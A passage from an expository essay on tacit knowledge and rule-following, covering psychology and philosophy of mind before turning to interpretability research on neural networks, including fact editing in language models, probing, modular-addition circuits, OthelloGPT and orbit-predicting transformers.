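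In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then took part in what seemed to be a separate task. Some learned "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, for which the expected answer was the brand Tide. Across eight such pairs, learning the related words doubled the average frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the word pairs, but they said they had named Tide because it was the best-known detergent or because their mothers used it.

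Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a problem from 1931 that resembles Köhler's. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to fix a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When somebody was stuck, Maier would walk past and brush against a cord, making it swing a little. People then typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Many said it had just come to them, and one psychology professor described a vision of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

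Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. Onlookers who hear only a description of an experiment tend to suggest the same causes as the people who took part. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, someone can have a relation clearly in mind and cite it as her reason, even though something else caused her to act.

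Critics soon argued that the conclusion was too broad. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that the effect of an experimental condition may be visible only to someone who compares groups. Each shopper saw one arrangement of stockings and could not know what she would have chosen from another. Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson's view was hard to refute, because the two could dismiss any correct report as a lucky guess.

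In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned whether the shoppers should have cited position to explain their choices. A shopper who works along the table from left to right, and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the last, will tend to choose a pair on the right. Position affects her choice, but at each step she acts on how the new pair compares with the one before. If she says she chose the last pair for its feel, she may have correctly reported what moved her, even though there was no real difference between the pairs.

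Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that how accurately people report their thoughts depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. People are bad at explaining afterwards why they did something, but much better at saying what they are thinking while they do it. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 aloud may say that four times 36 is 144, that twenty times 36 is 720, and that the total is 864. These thoughts direct what she does, because if she had said 154 instead of 144, she would have ended up with 874. But if someone asks how she knew that four sixes are 24, she will probably say that she just knew.

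## Is there anything between having an idea and merely acting as if one had it?

Someone who just knows that four sixes are 24 has no rule in mind, but something in her must produce the answer, because she gets it right every time. Ryle's regress doesn't show what such abilities consist of, or whether her answer is anything like the lamb's first steps.

In the 1970s, the designer of a chess program complained to Dennett about a rival program, saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Dennett pointed out that although the program contained many explicit representations, none of them amounted to "I should get my queen out early".

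A program could easily acquire such a habit by accident. Suppose it gets points for every square its pieces can move to. At the start of a game the queen can't move, because its own side's pieces block it. In the middle of an empty board it can reach 27 squares, while a rook can reach 14 and a knight eight. A program that counts squares will tend to bring the queen out, even if its programmer never considered when queens should move.

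Dennett thought the designer's remark described something real about the program. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a machine need not state every rule it runs on, for the reason Lewis Carroll gave, but must explicitly represent whatever it actually *thinks*. Neither answer does much to address a third possibility, that part of a machine corresponds to a rule without stating it.

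### Three ways to fit a rule

A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches what the rule prescribes, whatever produces that behaviour. It explicitly represents the rule if it stores a statement of the rule and consults it when acting, as when a program answers a question about the capital of France by looking up a sentence in its database. The philosopher Martin Davies used *tacit knowledge* for the case in between, where the rule is nowhere stated but an internal causal structure corresponds to it and guides what the system does.

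Showing that behaviour conforms to a rule explains very little, because the same behaviour conforms to many rules. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers conform to the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats, and also to the rule that animals with slit pupils are cats. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would show which rule fits better. But even the better rule would only describe the network's answers, which it might produce in some other way.

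The American philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar complaint in 1970 about the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that people tacitly know rules of grammar they can't state. Quine saw no reason to believe that one set of rules guides speakers and another doesn't if both sets fit everything the speakers say and they can state neither.

When Whewell says the lamb acts "as if" it had an idea, he claims only that its behaviour conforms to that idea. His notion of practically possessing an idea looks more like tacit knowledge, though the comparison is ours. But explicit representation is not the same as insight, since a database can contain a sentence about Paris without being able to contemplate Paris or the sentence.

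### A language with a hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans showed how Quine's question could have an answer. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), he describes a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "Ann is tall", so the language has a hundred sentences.

Two people understand all hundred sentences. The first has a hundred separate dispositions, each for understanding one sentence, like a tourist who has memorised a phrasebook. The second has twenty, one for each name and each predicate, and a rule for combining them. They give the same answer when asked what any of the sentences means.

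The difference between the two speakers appears when they learn, forget or correct something. Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences about Ann and the ten in which somebody is tall, which makes nineteen because "Ann is tall" belongs to both groups. The second speaker now has what she needs to understand the other 81, while the first still has to be taught each of them separately.

| What happens | A hundred separate dispositions | Twenty dispositions and a rule |
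|---|---|---|
| She learns the 19 sentences with "Ann" or "tall" | Understands 19 | Understands 100 |
| One disposition fails | Loses 1 sentence | Loses 10 |
| "Ann" turns out to name someone else | Makes 10 corrections | Makes 1 correction |
| She learns an eleventh name from one sentence | Gains 1 sentence | Gains 10 |

A patient who can no longer understand any sentence about Ann, but still understands all the others, is therefore good evidence for the second arrangement. The first speaker could lose the same ten sentences only through ten separate failures. If ten of her hundred dispositions failed at random, the chance that they would be exactly the ten about Ann is about one in 17 trillion.

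Evans meant these dispositions to be real states of the speaker, not just a summary of what she would say. On this view, speakers follow whichever set of rules matches how their understanding is structured, and Quine's question is empirical.

The rule of combination raises the same kind of question on a smaller scale. Each predicate might have its own way of attaching to a name, which makes twenty parts, or one extra part might attach them all, which makes twenty-one. In 1987 Davies wrote a paper on whether this five per cent difference can matter. It could matter to a patient, because if there is a twenty-first part, damage to it might leave her able to recognise every name and predicate but unable to understand any sentence.

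### One cause for many answers

Patterns of learning and loss can mislead us about what guides a speaker. Suppose a computer works out all hundred sentences from twenty entries, prints them in a phrasebook and gives the book to a traveller. When the computer receives an eleventh name, it prints ten more lines. The traveller seems to learn like Evans's second speaker, but he is consulting a list, and if he tears out a line he loses only that sentence. To find out what guides him now, we have to look at how he produces his answers.

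Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which he set out in 1990, concerns this present structure. Budding explains his three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

1. *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. *Causal systematicity.* If several answers share a pattern, one mechanism must be responsible for all of them. The same part of the network must be at work whenever it places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, however the sentence begins.
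3. *Syntactic structure.* The inputs of one kind must share some physical property that brings them to the right mechanism. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here. The property works like the notches on a key.

An experimenter can test the second condition by altering the mechanism for the Eiffel Tower. The network should then change its answer to every sentence about the Eiffel Tower but still place the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. If the network had memorised each sentence separately, the same kind of alteration would change only one answer.

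The test gives a clear result for the chess program that counts squares. Its early queen moves have a common cause, but the same cause also brings out its knights and bishops. If the programmer reduced the points for open squares, all these pieces would stay on their starting squares longer. Since nothing in the program deals specifically with queens, it contains a rule about squares and merely conforms to one about queens. Another program might lose its queen in the same way because of a component whose only effect was to bring the queen out early.

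Davies thought that *connectionist* networks, the ancestors of today's neural networks, would fail his third condition. These networks consist of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, and they represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had argued that these patterns vary with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs from the one in "drinking coffee", and the two may have no part in common. Without a shared property, the two patterns need not go through the same mechanism, so Davies did not credit such networks with tacit knowledge.

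Davies's condition seems too strict. A lock will open for a slightly worn key, and a mechanism in a network might likewise respond to any pattern close enough to a certain type. The condition puts a network that can handle new phrases about coffee in the same class as a phrasebook that can't, even though this difference is what made Evans's example interesting.

### Why a tacit state is not a belief

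A stored rule of grammar may guide a speaker all her life without her believing it. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich gave two reasons for distinguishing such states from beliefs. The speaker has no conscious access to them, and they are inferentially isolated, meaning they hardly ever combine with her beliefs to produce new ones.

English speakers, for example, add an *s* sound to "cat" and a *z* sound to "dog", depending on whether the vocal cords vibrate at the end of the word, and most have never noticed. Suppose a linguist tells one of them that if English follows this rule, a certain professor's theory is wrong. She has followed the rule since she was small, and she believes the linguist, but she doesn't conclude that the theory is wrong. If she also *believed* that English follows the rule, she could easily draw that conclusion.

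Evans made the point with poison. A rat that has fallen ill after eating something shows what it has learned by not eating it again. A man who believes that the stuff is poisonous may also leave it alone, but he could put it in his neighbour's soup, warn the children, or take a tiny amount each day to build up resistance. His belief can serve any number of projects, depending on what else he believes and wants. (Real rats do somewhat better than Evans's. In the devaluation experiments, they also stop working for food that has made them ill.)

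In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans proposed a requirement on thought called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bill is angry must also be able to think that Ann is angry and that Bill is tall. If she couldn't, there would be no reason to say that she had separate ideas of Ann and of being tall. Hurley's monkey can reason about rank but perhaps not about fruit, and if it can't, it doesn't meet this requirement.

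The second speaker of Evans's language has dispositions for names and predicates that recombine in all hundred ways, but only when she is dealing with sentences. She therefore doesn't meet the constraint as easily as she may seem to. She can wonder whether Ann is really tall, but not whether her own rule of combination is a good one, unless she has learned about the rule some other way, such as by studying linguistics.

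Stich's two features correspond fairly closely to two of Whewell's remarks about instinct. Whewell said that the animal can't contemplate the principle that impels it, which is a lack of access, and that the ideas in instinct appear only in the action concerned, which is a kind of isolation. He treated these as if they went together, but an animal can lack access without isolation. A rat that stops working for spoiled food has combined two pieces of information, whether or not it can attend to either. The cases also differ because Stich was describing people, who have plenty of beliefs for a tacit state to be isolated from. In an animal with no beliefs, isolation would have to mean that one tacit state fails to combine with another.

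Isolation is also a matter of degree. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, remarks that a pianist who has trained only his hands will probably still be better at an organ's pedals than someone who has never played. He also recalls the psychologist Karl Lashley's demonstration that a rat in a maze learns more than a series of leg movements. It learns, roughly, how to get to the food. Whether Whewell's claim is true therefore depends on what counts as the action concerned. The claim is false of Lashley's rats if the action is moving the legs in a certain order, but it may be true if the action is getting to the food.

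### From knowledge in the system to knowledge for it

Evans and Stich distinguish tacit states from beliefs, but people can sometimes turn tacit knowledge into beliefs, as a child who speaks grammatically may grow up to write a grammar. In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith asked how this happens. A trained network stores what it has learned mixed together in its connections, so it can't pick out one piece and use it for something else. Dennett quotes their description of such information as knowledge *in* the system that is "not yet knowledge to the system". His own example is the newly hatched cuckoo, which "hasn't a clue" why it pushes its host's eggs out of the nest.

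Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's answer is *representational redescription*. Once a child can do something reliably, the child's mind forms a second, more general representation of what it already knows, and keeps the first for everyday use. The child can then vary the second one or apply it elsewhere. Karmiloff-Smith thought this happened more than once, making information available first to other parts of the mind, then to consciousness, and finally to speech. If she was right, there are at least two stages between a skill and a stated rule.

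They also considered how a network might carry out this redescription. Michael Mozer and Smolensky had found a way to strip a trained network down to its most important connections. A system could do this to a copy, leaving the working network intact, and then build a new structure from what remained, though they left open how. One of their examples was the psychologist James McClelland's model of children's judgements about balance scales. In Thomas, Mareschal and Knowland's *Taking Development Seriously*, McClelland recalls that Karmiloff-Smith thought such models had failed to address the more important part, the redescription.

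The best-known evidence for the theory is that children sometimes get worse at a task before they get better. In 1974 Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children between about four and nine to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some of the blocks had a weight hidden in one end. The youngest children pushed each block about until it felt steady, and balanced both the weighted and the ordinary ones. Six- and seven-year-olds placed every block on the bar at its middle, failed with the weighted ones, and often said those couldn't be balanced. The oldest children balanced both kinds.

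The children in the middle seem to have had the idea that things balance at the centre, and to have trusted it over what they could feel. Their failure is better evidence of an idea than the younger children's success, because a child who goes only by feel has no reason to give up on a particular block. Whewell's lamb also seems unlikely to make this mistake.

Drawing gives a more direct test of whether children can vary what they know. In *Constraints on representational change*, Karmiloff-Smith (1990) had 54 children aged between four and eleven draw a house, and then a house that doesn't exist. They did the same with a man and an animal. The tasks were meant to make them interfere with a routine they could already carry out quickly and well.

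Nearly all children can draw a man or a house, but they differ in how they can change the drawing. According to *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior* (2023), younger children changed only features of the thing they were drawing, for example by leaving out a house's door or making its windows oval. Children of eight to ten also moved parts around and added parts from other kinds of thing, drawing houses with wings and men with horses' legs. Karmiloff-Smith also thought that the younger children had to draw the parts in a fixed order. When she asked some five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads, they tended to draw the second head and then carry on with a second body.

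Later research supports the change with age but not the explanation for it. The children in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility* drew an ordinary man, a strange man and a man with a beard, and the young ones could alter a drawing halfway through. They also varied the order of the parts more than Karmiloff-Smith had predicted. Picard and Vinter (2005) reviewed this research in *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle* and found that children make more changes as they get older, but that the wording of the instructions affects how many they make. They judged that a fixed order constrains children less than people had supposed, though experimental results on this are mixed. According to *Development of graphic formulas for the depiction of familiar objects* (2023), Karmiloff-Smith later revised her suggestion that a drawing routine is a "compiled procedure", a sequence that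 runs as a single unit.

Perhaps, then, some four-year-olds could have drawn a winged house but didn't realise the experimenter wanted that sort of thing. A five-month study of 315 children aged six to nine suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Seeing pictures of pretend people helped the children straight away, but over time the younger ones went back to their usual ways of drawing, while the older ones didn't. If the younger children had only misunderstood the request, the pictures should have corrected that permanently, unless the children forgot what the pictures had shown them.

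It is also unclear whether redescription produces a new representation. Carassa and Tirassa (1994), in *Representational redescription and cognitive architectures*, argue that Karmiloff-Smith's model concerns how a mind uses its knowledge, not how it represents that knowledge. A child who draws a winged house may have a second, more flexible representation of houses, or she may have found more uses for the one she had. This matters less for Whewell's distinction than for a theory of the mind's architecture, because he defined speculative possession of an idea by what a person can do with it. Browne (2019), in *Putting knowledge to work*, likewise explains the flexibility of explicit knowledge partly by its *inferential integration*, or how well it connects with the rest of what someone knows, which is the opposite of the isolation Stich describes.

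### Does it take words?

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that language was a result of the ability to redescribe, and that some mammals without language might share the ability. Dennett thought that the ability was instead a result of language, or at least that it depends on learning to talk. In his example, a mother says, "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and the child repeats it whenever she goes near the stove, at first with very little idea of what it means. Gradually she gets into the habit of commenting on what she does, partly in nonsense. The words become familiar objects in her memory before she understands them, and because they are separate from the experiences they go with, she can recall and compare them when there is no stove nearby.

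Dennett compares this to searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key and ticking each box after searching it. The mark has to be distinctive, unlike a faint smudge or a dented corner, which the box might have had already. He suggests that a word makes a good mental label for a similar reason, and that a concept may be such a label, with or without the sound of the word attached.

This leads him to a conclusion about animals much like Whewell's, though he doesn't mention Whewell. A dog may tell cats from other things as well as we do, but it "cannot consider its concept" of a cat or ask itself whether it knows what cats are. A polar bear deals with snow far more expertly than a lion would, and we can find out by experiment exactly what the bear treats as snow, but the bear can't consider snow in general.

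Sheba, the chimpanzee who chose correctly with numerals but not with sweets, offers Dennett some support. The numerals were labels of the sort he describes: distinctive, arbitrary and separate from the food. But people designed the labels and taught them to her. Her case suggests that labels can help an animal use a relation it otherwise can't, but leaves open whether an animal could come up with labels by itself. Dennett raises Clark's nutcrackers as a possible case. These birds bury seeds and may use the mess they leave at an emptied store as a sign not to search there again, though they would make the mess even if it didn't serve as a sign.

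His account also has a gap, which he admits. A child learns from a label only when she understands it, and he explains much better how she acquires labels than how she comes to understand them. The six-year-olds in the block-balancing research had also been talking for years before they applied a theory to blocks, so even if speech is necessary for the change, it doesn't bring it about at once.

### Can a language model have tacit knowledge?

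LLMs are connectionist networks, so Davies's argument seems to rule out tacit knowledge in them. Budding argues that they can have it, accepting his first two conditions but weakening the third. An LLM turns each word into a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings tend to lie close together in that space. Budding proposes that inputs about the same thing needn't share an identical property, as long as the model places them close enough together for the same mechanism to process them.

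This repair is reasonable, though it may be unnecessary for single words. In most LLMs the first list of numbers for "coffee" is the same in every sentence, and only later layers adjust it to the context. Facts are harder, because "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To climb Gustave Eiffel's famous landmark, I took a train to" call for the same answer but have almost no words in common. Closeness also isn't enough by itself. A model may place "hot" and "cold" near each other because they occur in similar sentences, but it still needs to distinguish them.

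The most important question is whether one mechanism underlies all the answers about a given fact. To answer it, Budding relies on an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). They first looked for where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They scrambled the model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. The most important pieces included certain modules in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues suggested that when such a module receives the pattern for a subject, it adds a pattern for what the model has learned about that subject.

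They then changed the connections in one of these modules so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After the edit, the model usually gave the new answer to rewordings of the sentence as well as to the original, and mostly left unrelated facts alone. This is how a model should react if it uses a common mechanism for the different wordings. If it had memorised each sentence separately, it would still have answered Paris to the rewordings.

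Budding calls the evidence preliminary, for several reasons. Some edits failed to carry over to rewordings of the same fact, and others disturbed facts they should have left alone. The same units may take part in many different processes, with no neat component for each fact. The model she discusses, GPT-J, is an early one. The most serious problem is that edits in other layers worked about as well as edits where the first step had located the fact, as Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found.

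This result makes a successful edit weaker evidence of a common mechanism. An edit may override what the model would have done without altering the structure that used to do it, so the place where the edit works may not be where the model originally determined its answer. The edit does show that the model processes sentences about the Eiffel Tower through some common part, which it wouldn't do if it stored each sentence separately, like a phrasebook. It doesn't show how large that part is, or whether it is in one place. Researchers have since traced some of the circuits in trained networks in more detail.

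Rewordings are also an easy test. A model that *believed* the Eiffel Tower was in Rome should conclude, for example, that visitors to the tower need to know some Italian. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits have such consequences. If a model learns that Jack Depp is a son of Johnny Depp, it should also count him as a brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The editing methods they tried often failed to produce such changes. That could be a fault in the methods, which force in a fact without the connections that ordinary training would give it. On this evidence, though, the edited fact behaves like one of Stich's isolated states, because it guides what the model says about the tower but has much less effect on anything else.

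### Should anyone call it knowledge?

Philosophers have objected to the term "tacit knowledge" since long before LLMs existed. On the usual view, knowing something involves believing it, and believing that Paris is the capital of France requires some idea of France and of what a capital is. But a speaker can get her plurals right without any idea of what a voiced consonant is. Budding acknowledges the objection but sets it aside, because she is interested in what explains a model's behaviour, and the name doesn't affect that.

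She also points out that a rule may be tacit in two senses. It may be hard for an observer to read off, or it may be a structure that nobody could describe as a rule even in principle. Neither sense determines whether the system can use the rule as a person uses a belief. Better tools could let an engineer read every rule in a model without giving the model any more access to them, just as a linguist who writes down the rule for plurals doesn't thereby make the speakers she recorded aware of it.

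A more modest proposal is to credit LLMs with *instrumental knowledge*, which consists in having certain abilities. How much *worldly* knowledge they have, the kind people ordinarily have, is a separate question that depends on how far those abilities draw on a structured model of the world. This distinction avoids a dispute about the word "knowledge", but instrumental knowledge includes any way of having the ability, even some that Davies wanted to exclude.

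Meng's edits give a simpler reason to be careful with the word "knowledge". When an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the structure responsible may meet all of Davies's conditions just as well as the structure that used to place it in Paris. But nobody can *know* that the tower is in Rome, because it isn't. Davies's conditions therefore pick out something that guides behaviour whether it is true or false, which is better called a *representation*.

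## What have researchers found inside neural networks that behave as if they understood?

A neural network is in one way easier to study than a wasp or a rat, because researchers can record every number inside it and change any of them. Each unit responds to an input with a number called its *activation*. A large network produces too many activations for anyone to read, so researchers usually pick one piece of information and ask whether the activations contain it and whether the network uses it.

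### Reading a state and changing it

To find out whether a language model keeps track of singular and plural subjects when it chooses between "is" and "are", researchers can run it on sentences whose subjects they have labelled and record its activations. They then train a much simpler program, called a *probe*, to tell singular from plural using the activations alone. A *linear* probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

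The researchers then change the activations so that the probe reads "plural" where it used to read "singular", and check whether the model switches from "is" to "are". Millière and Buckner call the two requirements the *information condition* and the *use condition*. As evidence of use, they cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, in which erasing information about number from a model's activations made it worse at choosing verbs. They also suggest that when a model gets a verb wrong without any intervention, researchers can check whether the probe reads the wrong number, and whether correcting the number also corrects the verb. If both happen, the model probably chose the wrong verb because it had represented the subject's number incorrectly.

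Decoding information from a network isn't enough to show that the network uses it, partly because the probe may compute the information itself. The moves in a board game determine where the pieces are, so a probe powerful enough to learn the rules could work out the board position from a record of the moves alone. A network may also contain information that it never uses, as a bruise contains information about a blow.

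Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found a clear example of information that a network holds but does not use. They trained a small network to take a swinging pendulum's angle and speed and predict both a moment later. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then replaced the energy reading in the activations with one from a different swing. This changed the network's prediction no more than pushing the activations in a random direction did.

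When Liao and Cao attached a new output to the same activations and trained it to give the highest point of the swing, the same change in energy altered the answer as it should. This makes sense because the height of a swing depends on its energy, while a network that already has the angle and speed can predict the next moment without it. Liao and Cao warn that their method can underestimate how much a network uses the energy, because if the network stores it in several places, overwriting one copy leaves the others intact.

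### Adding on a circle

A network that does only one kind of sum gives the fullest example of what researchers can learn from looking inside. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. Just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, 55 + 71 is 13 on this clock, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

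There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, such sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It was a small *transformer*, the design most LLMs use. The researchers represented the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55. The network soon got all the training sums right but most of the others wrong, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy *grokking*.

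Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents each number as a position on a circle. If the circle has 113 equal steps, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2. Turning through both angles gives 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. The network doesn't need a separate procedure for subtracting 113, because a full turn leads back to the start.

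The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles. If *A* and *B* are the angles for the two numbers, it combines them according to the identity

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

For 55 and 71, this gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer from 0 to 112 by turning back through that answer's angle, *C*:

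cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*.

The score reaches its maximum, 1, when turning back leads exactly to the start, and this happens only for the right answer.

On this circle, though, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, hardly less than 13. The network gets round this by using five faster circles, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as long. On the first of these, 14 scores only 0.71, but 21 now scores 0.998, because eight of the longer steps go almost exactly once round. The network adds up the scores from all five circles, and only the right answer does well on every one. If the circles count equally, the scores are:

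| Answer | ×14 | ×35 | ×41 | ×42 | ×52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 14 (next number) | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 29 (joint runner-up) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Anyone can describe correct addition in terms of circles, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made it clearly worse. Removing everything except those five cut its error by 70 per cent, apparently because the rest was left over from memorising. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in its main layer with trigonometric formulas, and the network got as many sums right as before. A network that had memorised all 12,769 answers would give the same outputs, but there would be no reason to expect it to depend on five particular frequencies.

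The researchers also looked at how the circles developed during training. The network only memorised for the first 1,400 passes, then built up the circles over the next 8,000, while its answers to new sums hardly improved. Those answers suddenly got better after that, as a penalty on large weights gradually removed the memorised answers. Thorndike took slow improvement as a sign that a cat had not seen how a loop worked, and Köhler took a sudden solution as a sign of insight. In this network, a gradual change in the mechanism led to a sudden change in behaviour, so the shape of a learning curve is poor evidence for either conclusion.

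Later work has confirmed the main result but shown that other mechanisms are possible. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the result and extended the account to other mathematical operations. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found similar periodic patterns in networks that add more than two numbers, though the delayed jump became weaker as the sums got longer. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how the circles emerge from random starting weights.

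Whewell's lamb moves its legs roughly as an engineer would calculate, but nobody knows whether anything in it corresponds to the calculation. The addition network does have a part that corresponds to the calculation, and that part guides every answer. But the network can use its circles only to add two numbers. It can't consider whether *a* + *b* always equals *b* + *a*, even though its mechanism guarantees it.

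### A board that the network never saw

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on the moves of Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

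The network was trained only on sequences of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without the board or the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99 per cent of the moves it predicts are legal. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a network without any of the games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, and it still predicted legal moves in them.

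Li compares the network to a crow that listens to two people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players find seeds beside its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li and colleagues did something similar to the network. They trained probes to read the colour on each square from its activations, with an error as low as 1.7 per cent, then changed the activations as if a disc had flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

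However, their probes were nonlinear, and linear ones did badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probes might therefore have computed the state of the board themselves, rather than finding it in the network. Neel Nanda, who led the addition study, and two colleagues largely answered this worry later in 2023. They trained linear probes to look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and these read the board almost perfectly. The change is natural because both players follow the same rule of trapping the other's discs.

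A sceptic may still object that a suitable program could also read the jet streams off a climate model, which has no variable for them and surely doesn't understand them. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz reply that the board is easy to read, that the network's internal directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, and that changing the internal board changes the moves. The last reply is the strongest. They admit that the probing method can partly produce a spatial pattern like the one between neighbouring squares.

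Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello could use the board position in a new task. They gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the networks a little further on a few labelled games, and had them label others. Two games can reach the same position by different moves, and a network that relies on the board position should give them the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of one that had never been trained on Othello. Training on Othello helped four other types of network, but none reached 0.7.

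In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board. The board they produced was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The networks seem to have recovered as much of the board as they needed for their original task.

Other researchers found a collection of narrow rules in the Othello transformer. One rule updates certain squares only when somebody plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are full. Some units track how far the game has gone and favour edge squares towards the end. Nanda and his colleagues also noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game. These findings are compatible with the experiments in which changing the internal board changed the moves, because a network can keep a board up to date with many local rules and work without it when a shortcut is available.

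*MetaOthello* (2026) provides evidence that such a board isn't always tied to one set of rules. Its networks learned ordinary Othello and a variant together. For one variant, researchers could steer the network's moves by changing the board with a probe trained on the ordinary game, and this worked about as well as using a probe trained on the variant. The network could therefore use the same board in two games, which goes slightly beyond a single routine, though it only predicted moves in both.

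### Orbits without Newton?

The German astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun. For masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*, the force is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *G* is a constant, so a planet twice as far away feels a quarter of the force.

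Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned the Newtonian laws that explain them. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions of the remaining forces were poor.

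The researchers also trained the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Across five samples of simulated galaxies, the program found five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. One of them was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers did the same with a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and speeds, the program found Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network relied on separate rules of thumb rather than a single law.

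Two replies appeared in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and varied how many past positions the network could see. Linear probes then gave these results:

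| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A little mechanics explains the pattern. If a planet has acceleration *a*, then after a short time *t* its next position is roughly

next = 2 × present − previous + *at*².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In the units that Liu and colleagues used, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1, so with *t* = 0.2 the bend is 0.04, and at distance 2 it is 0.01. A network that is given only two positions has to calculate the bend accurately each time, whereas one that is given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Fitting an ellipse also predicted better over long stretches, because errors in single positions matter less.

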